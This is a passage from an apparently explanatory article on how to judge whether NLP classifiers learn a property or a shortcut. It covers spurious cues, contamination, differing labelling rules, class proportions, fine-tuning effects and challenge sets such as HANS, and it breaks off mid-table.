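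In the earlier example of student essays and forum posts, the length-only model scores higher than the property-only model in both domains as long as length is right more than 85% of the time on the forum posts. The scores of models that follow length on only some of the sentences fall on a line between these two. If length is right 90% of the time on the forum posts, each extra point on the essays comes with an extra half point on the forum posts. If length is right only 50% of the time there, each extra point on the essays comes with a loss of 3.5 points on the forum posts.

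Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo (2024), in *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, give a more general condition for exposing a shortcut. The correlation between the label and the non-causal features must either reverse in the target domain or have a sufficiently lower signal-to-noise ratio there. A cue that is only slightly less reliable does not meet this condition. The later study by Salaudeen and colleagues proves that accuracy on the line disappears when the conditions for exposing a shortcut hold. They call benchmarks that fail these conditions "misspecified".

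Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) illustrates the danger with a model trained to detect collapsed lungs in medical images. Many of the images showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after diagnosis. A model that relies on the tube would do well on images from any other hospital where most patients already had one, but it would miss patients whose condition nobody had yet noticed. Salaudeen and colleagues suggest finding better test data by looking for "natural interventions" such as a pandemic, presumably because a sudden event can break correlations that normally hold everywhere.

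However, accuracy on the line does not prove that the cue still works in the target domain. The argument assumes that the models differ in how much they rely on the cue. Suppose instead that every model follows length on half of the sentences, and the models differ only in how well they recognise reasons. In a forum where length is useless, all of them would lose accuracy, but their ranking would stay the same because those better at recognising reasons would still score higher in both domains. The points would form a rising line even though every model relied on a shortcut that had failed.

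A negative correlation between in-domain and cross-domain accuracy does not prove that models rely on a shortcut, either. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, found that noisy data combined with nuisance features, which are irrelevant to the task, can be enough to produce one.

### Failures that an average can hide

A target domain can contain some texts where the cue works and others where it misleads. If the texts where it works have more influence on the overall score, models that rely on the cue will seem to transfer well. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces OODSelect, a method for finding the texts where the cue misleads.

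They first trained hundreds or thousands of models on the source and recorded which of them classified each target example correctly. OODSelect then searches for a subset of a given size on which the models with higher in-domain accuracy do worse. It gives every example a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights step by step to make the correlation as low as possible. The table shows the results for five datasets:

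| Dataset | Examples in the unseen domain | Correlation on all of them | Examples selected | Correlation on the selected ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 52,823 | 0.98 | 25,000 | −0.96 |
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 0.85 | 55,000 | −0.46 |
| Terra Incognita (wildlife photographs) | 6,122 | 0.89 | 1,500 | −0.40 |
| VLCS (photographs of objects) | 2,656 | 0.95 | 800 | −0.33 |
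| PACS (sketches of objects) | 3,929 | 0.81 | 250 | −0.30 |

CivilComments, the only text dataset, contains comments from news sites. Its domains differ in the demographic groups involved, such as Muslims or women. The researchers trained 710 models on it, ranging from BERT to GPT-2. Models with better in-domain scores did better overall on comments from the unseen domain, but worse on nearly half of them.

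Selecting examples after seeing the results would be unfair if the aim were to estimate how often models fail, because OODSelect searches for the most negative correlation it can find. With so many examples to choose from, it might also find a negative correlation that was just noise. The researchers checked for this and for several other explanations.

They used 60% of the models to select the examples, 20% to tune the method, and 20% to calculate the correlations, so noise in the first group's answers would not have carried over to the last. The result also held for X-rays when the models used for selection and testing had different architectures, although the correlations were weaker. But all the models were evaluated on the same examples, so this control shows that the pattern holds for other models of similar kinds, not that a fresh sample of comments would contain a similar subset.

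Reducing the number of comments doesn't produce the effect, because random subsets of 25,000 comments had a correlation of 0.98, the same as the full set. Difficulty doesn't explain it either, because among the comments that models most often got wrong, the correlation was about zero for small subsets and strongly positive for larger ones. A correlation based only on the models' ranks limits the influence of a few unusual models. For the selected comments it was −0.73, which is weaker but still clearly negative.

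The size of the subsets is also evidence that OODSelect can't produce a negative correlation from just any data. In PACS, it found a negative correlation of at least 0.3 on only 6% of the examples. If it could produce one from any data, it should have found larger subsets there as well.

Label proportions could still explain part of the result for CivilComments. A weak model that calls every comment harmless would score perfectly on a subset of only harmless comments. A better model that finds many of the toxic comments but raises a few false alarms would score lower there, even with no shortcut involved. The researchers ruled this out for the X-rays, where 39% of the selected images and 38% of all images had the label "No Finding", but that check does not cover CivilComments.

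It is also unclear what the selected comments have in common. For the X-rays, the researchers used medical records and found that 68% of the selected patients had one group of conditions affecting the lining of the lung, compared with 61% of all patients. For photographs in other datasets, they asked language models to describe what was distinctive about the selected ones, but the descriptions were inconsistent. A correlation also does not show whether the better models are slightly or much less accurate than the weaker ones on these comments.

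The researchers argue that a correlation can be spurious even if it helps models across a whole new domain. A bias, such as an association between certain jobs and men, can be common in both the training and test data and still lead to errors about the people it doesn't fit. The same argument applies to claims about learning, because a cue can raise the average score in every available dataset without being the property itself.

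### Domains that the model met in pretraining

Salaudeen and colleagues also tested models that link images and text, without training them on the source domain. On the selected subsets of five image datasets, these models showed no reversal, and the correlations ranged from 0.62 to 1.00. The researchers warn against taking this as evidence of robustness. Without training on the source, both domains may have been equally new to the models. Alternatively, both may have been in the models' pretraining data, since many of the datasets are public.

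*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) provides the best measurement of what such exposure can do. It studies CLIP, a model trained on images and captions from the web, including many renditions such as sketches, paintings and clip art. Older image classifiers, trained mostly on photographs, did badly on renditions, and CLIP did much better. Many researchers took this as a sign that CLIP could generalise to new domains, although renditions were not new to it.

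Mayilvahanan and colleagues distinguish sample contamination, where the training data include copies or near copies of the test images, from domain contamination, where the training data include other images of the same kind, such as sketches of different objects. An earlier study had removed training images very similar to the test images and found that CLIP still did well. But at least 6.4% of the remaining images were renditions, so that study had dealt only with sample contamination.

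To remove the second kind, the researchers labelled 19,000 web images by hand, trained a classifier to separate photographs from renditions, and used it to build a collection of about 57 million photographs. They trained CLIP from scratch on this collection and compared it with versions trained on equally large collections that included renditions. They also removed photographs from the rendition test sets and renditions from the photograph test sets.

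| Training data (57 million images) | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.72% | 17.81% |
| Random sample of web images | 36.99% | 39.58% |
| Photographs, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 38.97% | 40.78% |

CLIP lost more than half of its accuracy on renditions when its training data contained none. Models that had trained on some renditions did slightly better on them than on photographs, so the loss was not simply because renditions are harder. The result was similar for training sets of 4 million to 57 million images, so more photographs did not make up for the missing renditions.

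The model trained only on photographs still learned something general, since its accuracy of 17.81% is far above chance on tests with hundreds of possible labels. Photographs also reduced the need for renditions in training. The more photographs the training data contained, the fewer renditions a model needed to reach a given accuracy on renditions.

The original rendition test sets made the problem look smaller than it was. The same model scored 21.98% on them, about four points more than on the cleaned ones, presumably because some of the supposed renditions were photographs.

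The comparison with CLIP is imperfect for text classifiers, because CLIP is trained on captions, and a caption such as "a sketch of a dog" works much like a label. A language model pretrained on forum posts usually gets no such label for whether a sentence is an argument. If it is then trained to identify arguments in student essays and can also identify them in forum posts, it may well have learned the property, helped by its earlier exposure to forum writing. Exposure to unlabelled text mainly weakens a different claim, that the model would do equally well on a kind of text absent from its training. Exposure to the labels, which is possible for UKP and the annotated discourse trees, is more serious because the model could then reproduce them from memory.

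Training data can also contain semantic duplicates of test items, which have the same content but different wording, such as a mathematics problem with new names and a rewritten story. The usual checks for contamination miss these duplicates because they look for matching strings of text. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched for them in all the data used to train Olmo 3, an open language model, after pretraining. They then fine-tuned Olmo 3 and other models on semantic duplicates, some found and some generated.

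Training on the duplicates also raised scores on other items in the same benchmark, including ones the researchers had held out, but not on related benchmarks. Training on texts that were similar but not duplicates had no such effect, so familiarity with the topic alone does not explain the gains. At realistic rates of contamination, semantic duplicates could raise scores on held-out items as much as exact copies could, or more.

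Deleting the contaminated items from a test set is therefore not enough, because scores on the remaining items may also be too high. A test on a related benchmark exposed the problem here, but it would not have if the training data had also contained duplicates from that benchmark. Companies seldom publish the data needed to check this.

### What "unseen" means for a pretrained model

It is hard to say which texts fall outside a language model's training distribution. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) attributes this partly to the difficulty of defining a natural distribution of language. Image researchers have a similar problem, since pretrained weights can carry information about a supposedly unseen test domain. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2024) recommends starting from weights learned without human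 labels, which leak less of this information. This helps little with language models, because their pretraining already needs no human labels and can still cover the test domain.

"Unseen" can mean at least four things:

| What the model has not seen | How researchers can arrange this | What else could explain a good score |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled examples from the domain, in fine-tuning or the prompt | Leave the dataset out | The texts or their labels were in the pretraining data |
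| The test texts | Search the training data for copies and paraphrases, or use newer texts | The model knows many similar texts |
| The labels | Label the texts afresh and keep the labels private | The model has seen other datasets with similar labels |
| Any text of that kind | Filter the training data and train a model from scratch | The two domains share an artefact |

Most studies of cross-domain transfer ensure only the first. The last is rarely possible with a large model, so researchers sometimes build a small one for the purpose. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) used TinyStories, short stories written by GPT-4 that should contain almost no typing errors, so a model trained from scratch on them has seen essentially none. The researchers could then add errors to a chosen percentage of the words and control exactly how far the test texts were from the training data. The drawback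 is that a small model trained on simple stories may behave quite differently from a large model trained on much of the web.

Broad pretraining also changes which tests are informative. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that it makes many target domains less unfamiliar, because the model has probably been trained on similar language. A model can then look robust on a benchmark that resembles its pretraining data, but fail when its goals, the way users interact with it or some hidden assumption changes. A classifier might similarly fail on a familiar kind of text that contains an unfamiliar artefact, or one that suggests the wrong label.

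A practical way to rule out memorised answers is to test the model on texts written after its training data were collected. Neither the texts nor their labels can have been in the training data, unless the texts copy older ones or the developer has since trained the model further. Researchers have to label the new texts themselves, ideally with the guidelines used for the older ones, so that the labels mean the same thing in both sets.

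A lower score on newer texts doesn't prove contamination, because changes in topics and vocabulary can also make those texts harder. Suppose a model scores 85% on older forum posts, which it may have memorised, and 75% on posts written after its training data end. If a similar model whose training data cover both periods scores about 85% on both sets, the newer posts are probably no harder, and the first model more likely scored lower because it hadn't seen them in training. If the second model also loses ten points, the newer posts are probably harder.

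A good score on the newer posts rules out memorised answers but not the other explanations. The model was still trained on many older posts of the same kind. If, before the cutoff, long posts were more likely to contain arguments, they probably still are, so a model that relies on length would do as well as before.

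## When does a model transfer badly although it has learned the property?

A model that has learned exactly what its training labels mean can still score badly on texts that other annotators labelled by different rules. Its score can also fall because positive examples are rarer in the target domain, because familiar words express a different judgement there, or because fine-tuning damaged something the pretrained model could do. Researchers can check for each of these causes, and they can check whether the target domain is harder by measuring the target drop.

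### Different labelling rules

Hate speech datasets are a well-documented case. *DefVerify* (Khurana, Nalisnick and Fokkens, 2024) compares the definitions behind six widely used English datasets. Some definitions count attacks on any group as hate speech, while others exclude attacks on historically dominant groups, so "white men are trash" is hate speech in one dataset but not in another. One definition doesn't mention target groups at all.

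Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko (2020), in *On Cross-Dataset Generalization in Automatic Detection of Online Abuse*, trained a classifier on about 160,000 Wikipedia discussion comments, labelled "toxic" if they were rude or aggressive enough to make someone leave the conversation. They then tested it on tweets from two other datasets. It flagged 94% of the tweets labelled abusive, 62% of the hateful ones, 35% of the racist ones and 26% of the sexist ones, and left 96% of the normal ones unflagged. The definition of "abusive" was close to that of "toxic", while the definitions of the other three labels were narrower and concerned particular targets.

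Different definitions probably explain part of this pattern, and *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (2021), a review, argues that different labelling criteria amount to different tasks. But the classifier may also have used swear words as a shortcut. In the most profane topic, it caught nearly every offensive tweet, whatever the label, but wrongly flagged about three quarters of the 50 or so normal tweets. The sexist and racist tweets have artefacts of their own. Two users wrote 65% of the hate speech in that dataset, according to the same review.

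The effect of instructions is clearer when the texts stay the same. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, gave the same 200 tweets to three groups of 20 annotators. Agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect), was 0.20 when they asked whether annotators personally found a tweet hateful, 0.15 with only a short definition and 0.78 with detailed guidelines. Two datasets can therefore share a one-sentence definition and still have quite different labels.

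Even the form of the question affects how people label data. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, asked some people whether a text or image had any of three features, and others whether it broke a rule against those features. The answers should logically match, but people reported the features more often than violations, by less than 8 percentage points for forum comments and by 15 to 20 for school meals. Models trained on the factual answers flagged too many violations.

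### Relabelling the target

To find out whether labelling rules explain a drop, researchers can relabel a sample of target texts under the source's rules and score the same predictions again. In the earlier example of essays and forum posts, the property-only model fell from 85% to 71% because the forum's annotators flipped a fifth of the labels. Relabelling the posts under the essay rules would bring it back to 85%. A model that relies on length would stay at 50% if length in the forum is unrelated to the label under both sets of rules.

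Korre, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Harmful Language Datasets*, came close to this design. They trained classifiers on four sets of labels, then had crowd workers relabel 1,000 other texts from the same sources under five definitions. These are the accuracies of the classifier trained on tweets labelled offensive or not:

| Labels on the test texts | Tweets (source) | Facebook posts | Wikipedia comments |
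|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| New: toxic | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| New: hateful, offensive, toxic or abusive | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| New: offensive | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| New: hate speech | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| New: abusive | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.60 |

With the original labels, the classifier scored 19 points lower on Facebook posts than on tweets. With the new "toxic" labels, the same classifier scored 11 points higher on Facebook posts than on tweets. The original Facebook labels marked aggression, including covert aggression, so a classifier trained to detect offensive language was being tested on a different property.

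The "offensive" labels should have helped most, but they lowered the score on all three sources, possibly because their definition came from a different dataset. The crowd workers' hate speech definition came from the tweet dataset itself, yet the score of a classifier trained on that dataset's hate speech labels still fell from 0.82 to 0.64 on its own source. Copying a definition evidently doesn't reproduce the original annotators' decisions. Agreement among the crowd workers was low, and the new labels may also have changed the previously balanced class proportions.

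Relabelling therefore needs a control, in which the same annotators also relabel some source texts. If the model loses as much accuracy on these as on the target texts, the annotators are not applying the source's rules. If accuracy on the target texts recovers after relabelling, this shows only that the model follows the source's rules, which may include the source annotators' biases.

Khurana and colleagues adjusted test labels to fit each dataset's definition, without new crowd workers. To do this, they marked features of the simple test sentences in HateCheck, such as the group attacked and whether the sentence threatens violence. They expected at least 80% accuracy on whatever a definition covered, but the models did much worse than on their own test sets. One model missed much of the hate against groups that its training corpus's definition includes. Conflicting definitions can't easily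 explain these failures, though the test sentences may have differed from the training texts in other ways.

With a prompted model, researchers can change the definition in the prompt. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher, 2025) did this with three large language models and three datasets. The definition affected performance, but not consistently across the models. If the score rises when the prompt contains the target dataset's definition, a mismatch between definitions is a likely cause of the poor transfer. If it doesn't, the model may just have made little use of the definition.

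Researchers can also relabel the source data. *Cross-Modal Transfer from Memes to Videos* (2025) relabelled memes using the video datasets' definitions before training on them. This can produce a better classifier for the target, but it doesn't explain why the original one failed.

### Different class proportions

Suppose a classifier catches 90% of positive texts and wrongly flags 10% of negative ones. If half of 1,000 texts are positive, it flags 450 correctly and 50 wrongly, so its precision and F1 are both 0.90. If only 100 of the 1,000 are positive, it flags 90 correctly and 90 wrongly, so the same classifier has a precision of 0.50 and an F1 of 0.64.

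*Steering LLMs?* (2026) rewrites F1 to show this dependence. If r is the recall, f the share of negative texts wrongly flagged and p the share of texts that are positive, then

F1 = 2r / (1 + r + f × (1 − p)/p)

It also proposes a calibrated F1, which uses the same reference value of p for every dataset. The correction can be large. Among the six datasets that Khurana and colleagues compared, one contains 54% hate speech and another 5%. The example classifier would have an F1 of 0.91 at 54% and 0.47 at 5%.

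Different class proportions may explain about half of the drop that Ren and colleagues found in offensive language detection. Their classifier's macro F1 fell from 0.795 on OLID to 0.431 on the English part of MLMA, a drop the researchers attribute mainly to different annotation standards. On OLID, the classifier caught 67.9% of offensive posts, and its macro F1 implies that it wrongly flagged about 10% of the others. With the same two rates, a classifier would have a macro F1 of only about 0.61 on the English MLMA texts, because 88% of them are offensive. Labelling rules, topics and artefacts could all have contributed to the remaining drop of about 0.18.

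Researchers can detect this cause by reporting the error rate for each class or using a measure that doesn't depend on the class proportions. *A Symmetric Loss Perspective of Reliable Machine Learning* (2021) recommends AUC or the balanced error rate, which is the average of the two classes' error rates. In the example, the balanced error rate is 10% in both cases. Separate rates also show failures that are hidden in a combined score. Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko's classifier had an overall macro F1 of 0.90 on the tweets but missed three quarters of the sexist ones.

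A ranking measure such as AUC can stay high while the classifier's decisions get worse, because the decisions also depend on a threshold. Most classifiers give each text a probability of being positive and flag it if that probability is above 0.5. Suppose half the training texts were positive and a new text gets a probability of 0.8, or odds of 4 to 1. If only a tenth of the target texts are positive, the starting odds are 1 to 9 instead of 1 to 1, so the text's odds become 4 to 9, a probability of 0.31. To make the fewest errors in the target, the classifier should flag only texts with an original probability above 0.9. This correction assumes that the probabilities were accurate in the source and that the texts within each class are of the same kind in both domains.

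Researchers can estimate the target's proportions without labels. *Fisher consistency for prior probability shift* (2017) compares several methods, including one called Adjusted Classify & Count. The share of texts that a classifier flags is rp + f(1 − p), which gives

p = (share flagged − f) / (r − f)

If the example classifier flags 18% of the target texts, the estimate is (0.18 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10), or 10%. But the method assumes that r and f are the same in the target as in the source, so it can fail if the model relied on an artefact or the labels mean something else. *Label-Space Mismatch Distorts Cross-Cohort Evaluation in Breast Cancer Molecular Subtyping* (2026) reports a related failure with medical data, where the target's annotation standard did not include one of the classes. The methods it tested for estimating proportions did not reveal this, so the correction had to be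 based on the dataset's documentation.

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Looking Beyond Label Noise*, tested how label proportions affect relation extraction, where a model identifies how two things named in a sentence are related. They drew five training sets of about 10,000 sentences from one dataset, changing only how common each label was. All three models did steadily worse as the training proportions moved away from those of the test set.

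They also adjusted thresholds on a dataset where 74% of the training sentences and 86% of the test sentences had the label "none". One model's F1 rose from 37.8 to 45.0 when it had to answer "none" whenever it was unsure. The adjustment made almost no difference on a dataset whose proportions matched, as expected if it mainly corrects for mismatched proportions. But they chose the thresholds using a fifth of the labelled test set, so the target was no longer unseen.

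A comparison between models is fair only if they are all tuned in the same way. In *LLM knowledge for improved Out-of-Distribution Tabular Prediction* (2026), a new method for medical tables seemed to improve F1 by 0.089 on diabetes data. The advantage disappeared when the baseline's threshold was also chosen on source data.

### Words that change their meaning for the label

A classifier trained on film reviews may learn that "unpredictable" is positive, because reviewers use it to praise plots. It may then misjudge car reviews, where the word is a complaint about steering. It is debatable whether such a cue is an artefact of the dataset or part of the property.

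On Gardner and colleagues' view, described earlier, "unpredictable" is as spurious as "pizza". On Eisenstein's it is not, because replacing it can change the sentiment. Nitish Joshi, Xiang Pan and He He, in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, go further and define two probabilities for a feature and a label:

- The probability of necessity applies to texts that have both the feature and the label. It is the chance that the label would change if something else that fits the context replaced the feature.
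- The probability of sufficiency applies to texts that have neither. It is the chance that adding the feature would produce the label.

Joshi and colleagues call a feature spurious to the extent that it is not sufficient for the label. A director's name in a film review is neither necessary nor sufficient, so a good model should ignore it. "Unpredictable" is often necessary for praise in a sentence like "the plot is unpredictable", because many other adjectives would make it a complaint. But it isn't sufficient, since adding it to a complaint about steering doesn't turn the complaint into praise. A good model has to use the word together with what it describes. Joshi and colleagues concede that their definition may be too strict for language, where context can alter the effect of almost any feature.

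"Unpredictable" would tend to signal praise in film reviews however researchers collected them, so it is not an artefact in the sense used here. A rule that treats it as praise everywhere is still a shortcut. Recognising praise partly depends on learning that people like unpredictable plots, but a model that has learned only this has learned the property for films and not for cars.

Two experiments by Joshi and colleagues show how a model can fail on new data without having learned an artefact. In the first, they trained a model on NLI pairs whose sentences shared most of their words, with the labels balanced so that the overlap could not predict the answer. The model still did badly on pairs with few shared words, especially on entailment. Pairs with many shared words often require recognising synonyms, such as "whole week" and "entire week", while pairs with few may require world knowledge,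 such as the fact that northern Canada is cold. In the second experiment, the groups differed only in whether the sentence ended with two exclamation marks, which are irrelevant to entailment, and performance varied little between them.

In the second, they compared two tests of whether a model wrongly treats shared words as a sign of entailment. RoBERTa-large correctly classified 93.6% of non-entailment pairs with high word overlap from MultiNLI, its training dataset, but only 56.2% of those in HANS, a test set designed to expose this shortcut. HANS uses constructions that are rare in MultiNLI, such as certain passives, so part of the low score may come from unfamiliar grammar rather than from the shortcut.

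To detect a domain-dependent cue word, researchers can check whether errors concentrate on texts that contain it, then ask people whether it affects the label the same way in both domains. They can also test the pretrained and fine-tuned models on short sentences that use the word about plots and about steering. If the pretrained model interprets the word correctly in both and the fine-tuned one doesn't, the problem probably arose in fine-tuning.

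### Damage done by fine-tuning

*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022) explains how a model that has learned a property can still transfer badly. A pretrained network turns an input into features, and a new final layer turns the features into a label. Fine-tuning changes both. The features of inputs like the training data change more than those of unfamiliar inputs, so the final layer no longer fits the unfamiliar inputs as well. Training only the final layer preserves the original features. The study found that this could be more accurate than full fine-tuning when the target was very different from the source, though it was less accurate in-domain. Training the final layer first and then fine-tuning the whole network improved accuracy in both settings.

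In the results described earlier, fine-tuning slightly lowered an emotion model's scores on other datasets, but XLNet detected intruder sentences far better after full fine-tuning than with its weights frozen. Freezing the weights helps only if the pretrained features already distinguish the labels well.

Researchers can test for this damage by training only a final layer on the frozen model, with the same source labels, and comparing it with the fine-tuned model on the target domain. If the frozen version does better, fine-tuning probably damaged something useful, and the fine-tuned model's low score is a poor measure of what the pretrained model represents.

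### Recovery with a few labelled examples

Another approach is to train the failing model briefly on labelled examples from the target. *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning* (2019) distinguishes three outcomes. If the gap closes and the source score stays high, this suggests that the model lacked only a little information missing from the source data. If both scores stay the same, this suggests a deeper difficulty with the new texts. If the source score falls, this suggests that the two datasets conflict, for example in their label proportions or artefacts.

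Ren and colleagues' results fit the third outcome. After training on 500 English MLMA texts, their classifier's average macro F1 rose from 0.431 to 0.510 on MLMA but fell from 0.795 to 0.435 on OLID. The OLID scores in the three runs were 0.371, 0.686 and 0.248, so the size of the fall is very uncertain. The gain on MLMA is modest, because always answering "offensive" would give a macro F1 of about 0.47. When they trained on the full MLMA training set, in three languages, and mixed in some OLID examples, the classifier scored 0.538 on English MLMA and still scored 0.754 on OLID. Most of the fall was therefore avoidable, and a fall in the original score does not by itself prove that two datasets are incompatible.

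A model that recovers after a little more training on target examples may not have already learned the property, since it may have learned the target's class proportions, labelling rules or artefacts, or even the property itself, from those examples. In *Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021), fine-tuning a model on 100 to 300 altered examples about tables improved its score on similar alterations but lowered it on the original test sets, so the model had not simply become better at the task.

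A few comparisons can narrow down the explanation. If the score recovers when the target examples are used only to reset the threshold, the model could already rank the texts well enough. If the same examples work much better on the source-trained model than on a fresh pretrained one, something from the source must have carried over. Ren and colleagues found this advantage with small samples. However, with 50 or 200 English texts, the fresh model repeatedly gave every text the same label, and the source-trained model sometimes did too. If the recovered model also improves on a second dataset that follows the target's labelling rules but comes from a different collection, it is less likely to have learned only the target's artefacts.

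## Is one unseen domain enough, and which other tests are needed?

A model can transfer well to one unseen dataset and fail on another, even if both test the same task. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two families of language models, OPT and OLMo2, on either SNLI or MultiNLI, then tested them on the other dataset and six more. They left out the neutral pairs, so guessing would be right half the time. These are the accuracies of the largest model in each family after training on 128 SNLI examples, averaged over three runs:

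| Test dataset | OPT-30B | OLMo2-32B |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI (in-domain) | 96.1 | 98.0 |
| MultiNLI | 86.0 | 84.1 |
| SciTail (science exam questions) | 76.8 | 60.7 |
| RTE (general entailment) | 70.7 | 70.9 |
| HANS (pairs that share most of their words) | 58.8 | 66.7 |
| ANLI (pairs that people wrote to fool models) | 53.0 | 65.4 |
| WNLI (what a pronoun refers to) | 52.0 | 73.9 |
| PAWS (similar words in a different order) | 49.7 | 69.6 |

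OPT-30B would appear to have learned a good deal about inference if it were tested only on MultiNLI, and nothing if it were tested only on PAWS. Which model looks better also depends on the dataset, since OPT-30B leads OLMo2 by 16 points on SciTail and trails it by 20 on PAWS. Part of OPT-30B's failure on PAWS may come from the labels, which mark paraphrase rather than entailment, and one sentence can entail another without paraphrasing it. But OLMo2 had the same training and did much better on PAWS.

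### What a second unseen dataset adds

Models that do better in-domain usually do better on unseen datasets too, so scores on any two unseen datasets tend to rise together. Boglioni and colleagues wanted to know whether the scores still go together once the in-domain score is taken into account. They used partial correlation, which works as follows:

1. At several points during fine-tuning, record the model's in-domain score and its score on each unseen dataset.
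2. For each unseen dataset, fit a curve that predicts its score from the in-domain score.
3. Subtract the predicted score from the actual one. If the curve predicts 75 on dataset A and 60 on dataset B, and the model scores 79 and 57, the remainders are +4 and −3.
4. Calculate the correlation between the remainders for A and those for B.

A positive result means that when the model does better than expected on A, it tends to do better than expected on B. If the curves are straight lines, the partial correlation follows from the three ordinary correlations between A, B and the in-domain score S:

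partial r(A,B) = (r(A,B) − r(A,S) × r(B,S)) / √((1 − r(A,S)²)(1 − r(B,S)²))

Suppose scores on test sets A and B each have a correlation of 0.9 with the in-domain score. If their correlation with each other is 0.81, their partial correlation controlling for the in-domain score is zero, and if it is 0.75, the partial correlation is −0.32. Scores on two test sets can therefore be strongly correlated only because both reflect what the in-domain test already measured.

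Boglioni and colleagues found no general pattern. The same two datasets could have a positive partial correlation for one model and a negative one for another, and larger models did not give more consistent results. They conclude that researchers should test on several unseen datasets.

Their evidence covers only one task, and no model received more than 128 training examples. Some scores varied by more than 20 points between the three runs, so some of the changes of sign may be due to chance. The researchers also could not establish whether the test sets were in the models' pretraining data.

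*Investigating the Generalizability of Pretrained Language Models across Multiple Dimensions* (Dutt, Ray Choudhury and colleagues, 2024) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. The researchers trained 72 models on all of SNLI and ranked them on SNLI and nine other inference test sets. Every pair of rankings had a correlation of at least 0.67, and they conclude that a model which generalises well in one way usually does so in others.

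But they did not remove the effect of the in-domain score. The formula above can be applied to their published correlations, at least as an approximation:

| Pair of test sets | Correlation | After removing the SNLI score |
|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI and ConjNLI (sentences with "and", "or" and similar words) | 0.89 | about 0.74 |
| HANS and ConjNLI | 0.76 | about 0.40 |
| ConjNLI and PMoNLI (swaps such as "flowers" for "plants") | 0.67 | about 0.01 |
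| HANS and PMoNLI | 0.69 | about −0.19 |

The two studies are therefore compatible. A generally stronger model is likely to rank higher on most test sets, which helps with choosing a model. But for some pairs of unseen test sets, doing better on one than the SNLI score predicts is almost unrelated to doing so on the other.

### The same training can produce different rules

Results can also vary between models that differ only by chance. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT on MultiNLI from the same pretrained weights. The copies differed only in the starting weights of the final classifier and the order of the training examples.

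The copies all scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MultiNLI. On HANS pairs where the hypothesis rearranges words from the premise but does not follow from it, their accuracy ranged from 5% to 55%. On pairs that simply swap the subject and object, such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", it ranged from 0% to 66%. A researcher who trained BERT only once could have reported either a total failure or a partial success. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that a later analysis found two groups of copies, one that used grammar and one that mostly ignored word order.

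Dutt and colleagues report much less variation, with a standard deviation of 1.2 points for three copies of the smaller BERT model, but that figure is for HANS as a whole. An average over a varied test set can hide important differences between copies. In the 100-copy experiment, the most variable of the six equal parts of HANS had a standard deviation of 12 points, which adds only about two points to the variation in the overall score.

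Chance in pretraining also affects results, and one experiment suggests that it can matter more than chance in fine-tuning. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, pretrained 278 small models on made-up statements about the positions of cities. They then fine-tuned each model to calculate angles between cities within the Americas or within the rest of the world, and tested it on questions that mixed the two. The final pretraining losses were all within 5% of one another, yet accuracy on the mixed questions ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. Changing the random choices in fine-tuning usually had a much smaller effect. The task is artificial, and few researchers can afford to pretrain a large model even twice, but the result suggests that several fine-tuning runs from one pretrained model can understate how much accuracy depends on chance.

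The usual error bars don't cover this variation, because they describe only the uncertainty from the limited number of test questions. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that its scores varied about twice as much between training runs as that uncertainty alone would produce.

### Partial-input baselines and cues they miss

More datasets and more runs don't help if every dataset contains the same cue. Hypothesis-only classifiers can find some of these cues without a transfer test, including in machine-written data. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that such classifiers, when trained on examples from one language model, did much better on examples from other language models than on SNLI. The language models' examples evidently share cues, so transfer between two machine-written datasets is weak evidence that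 a model has learned the property.

If a partial-input baseline fails, the dataset may still contain an artefact. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) demonstrates this by hiding the label in a pair of code words, one added to the premise and the other to the hypothesis. With letters for the code words, such a scheme could look like this:

| | Hypothesis contains X | Hypothesis contains Y | Hypothesis contains Z |
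|---|---|---|---|
| Premise contains A | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
| Premise contains B | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral |
| Premise contains C | Neutral | Contradiction | Entailment |

Each code word occurs equally often with all three labels, so a classifier that sees only one sentence can only guess, but one that sees both can get every label right without understanding either.

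Real datasets also have cues of this kind, such as the number of words that the premise and hypothesis share, which can't be counted from either sentence alone.

### Challenge sets: the case of HANS

A challenge set contains examples on which a suspected shortcut gives the wrong answer. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built HANS to test for three related shortcuts in inference:

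| Shortcut: assume that a premise entails... | Example where it fails |
|---|---|
| any sentence made from its words | "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not entail "The doctor paid the actor" |
| any unbroken run of its words | "The doctor near the actor danced" does not entail "The actor danced" |
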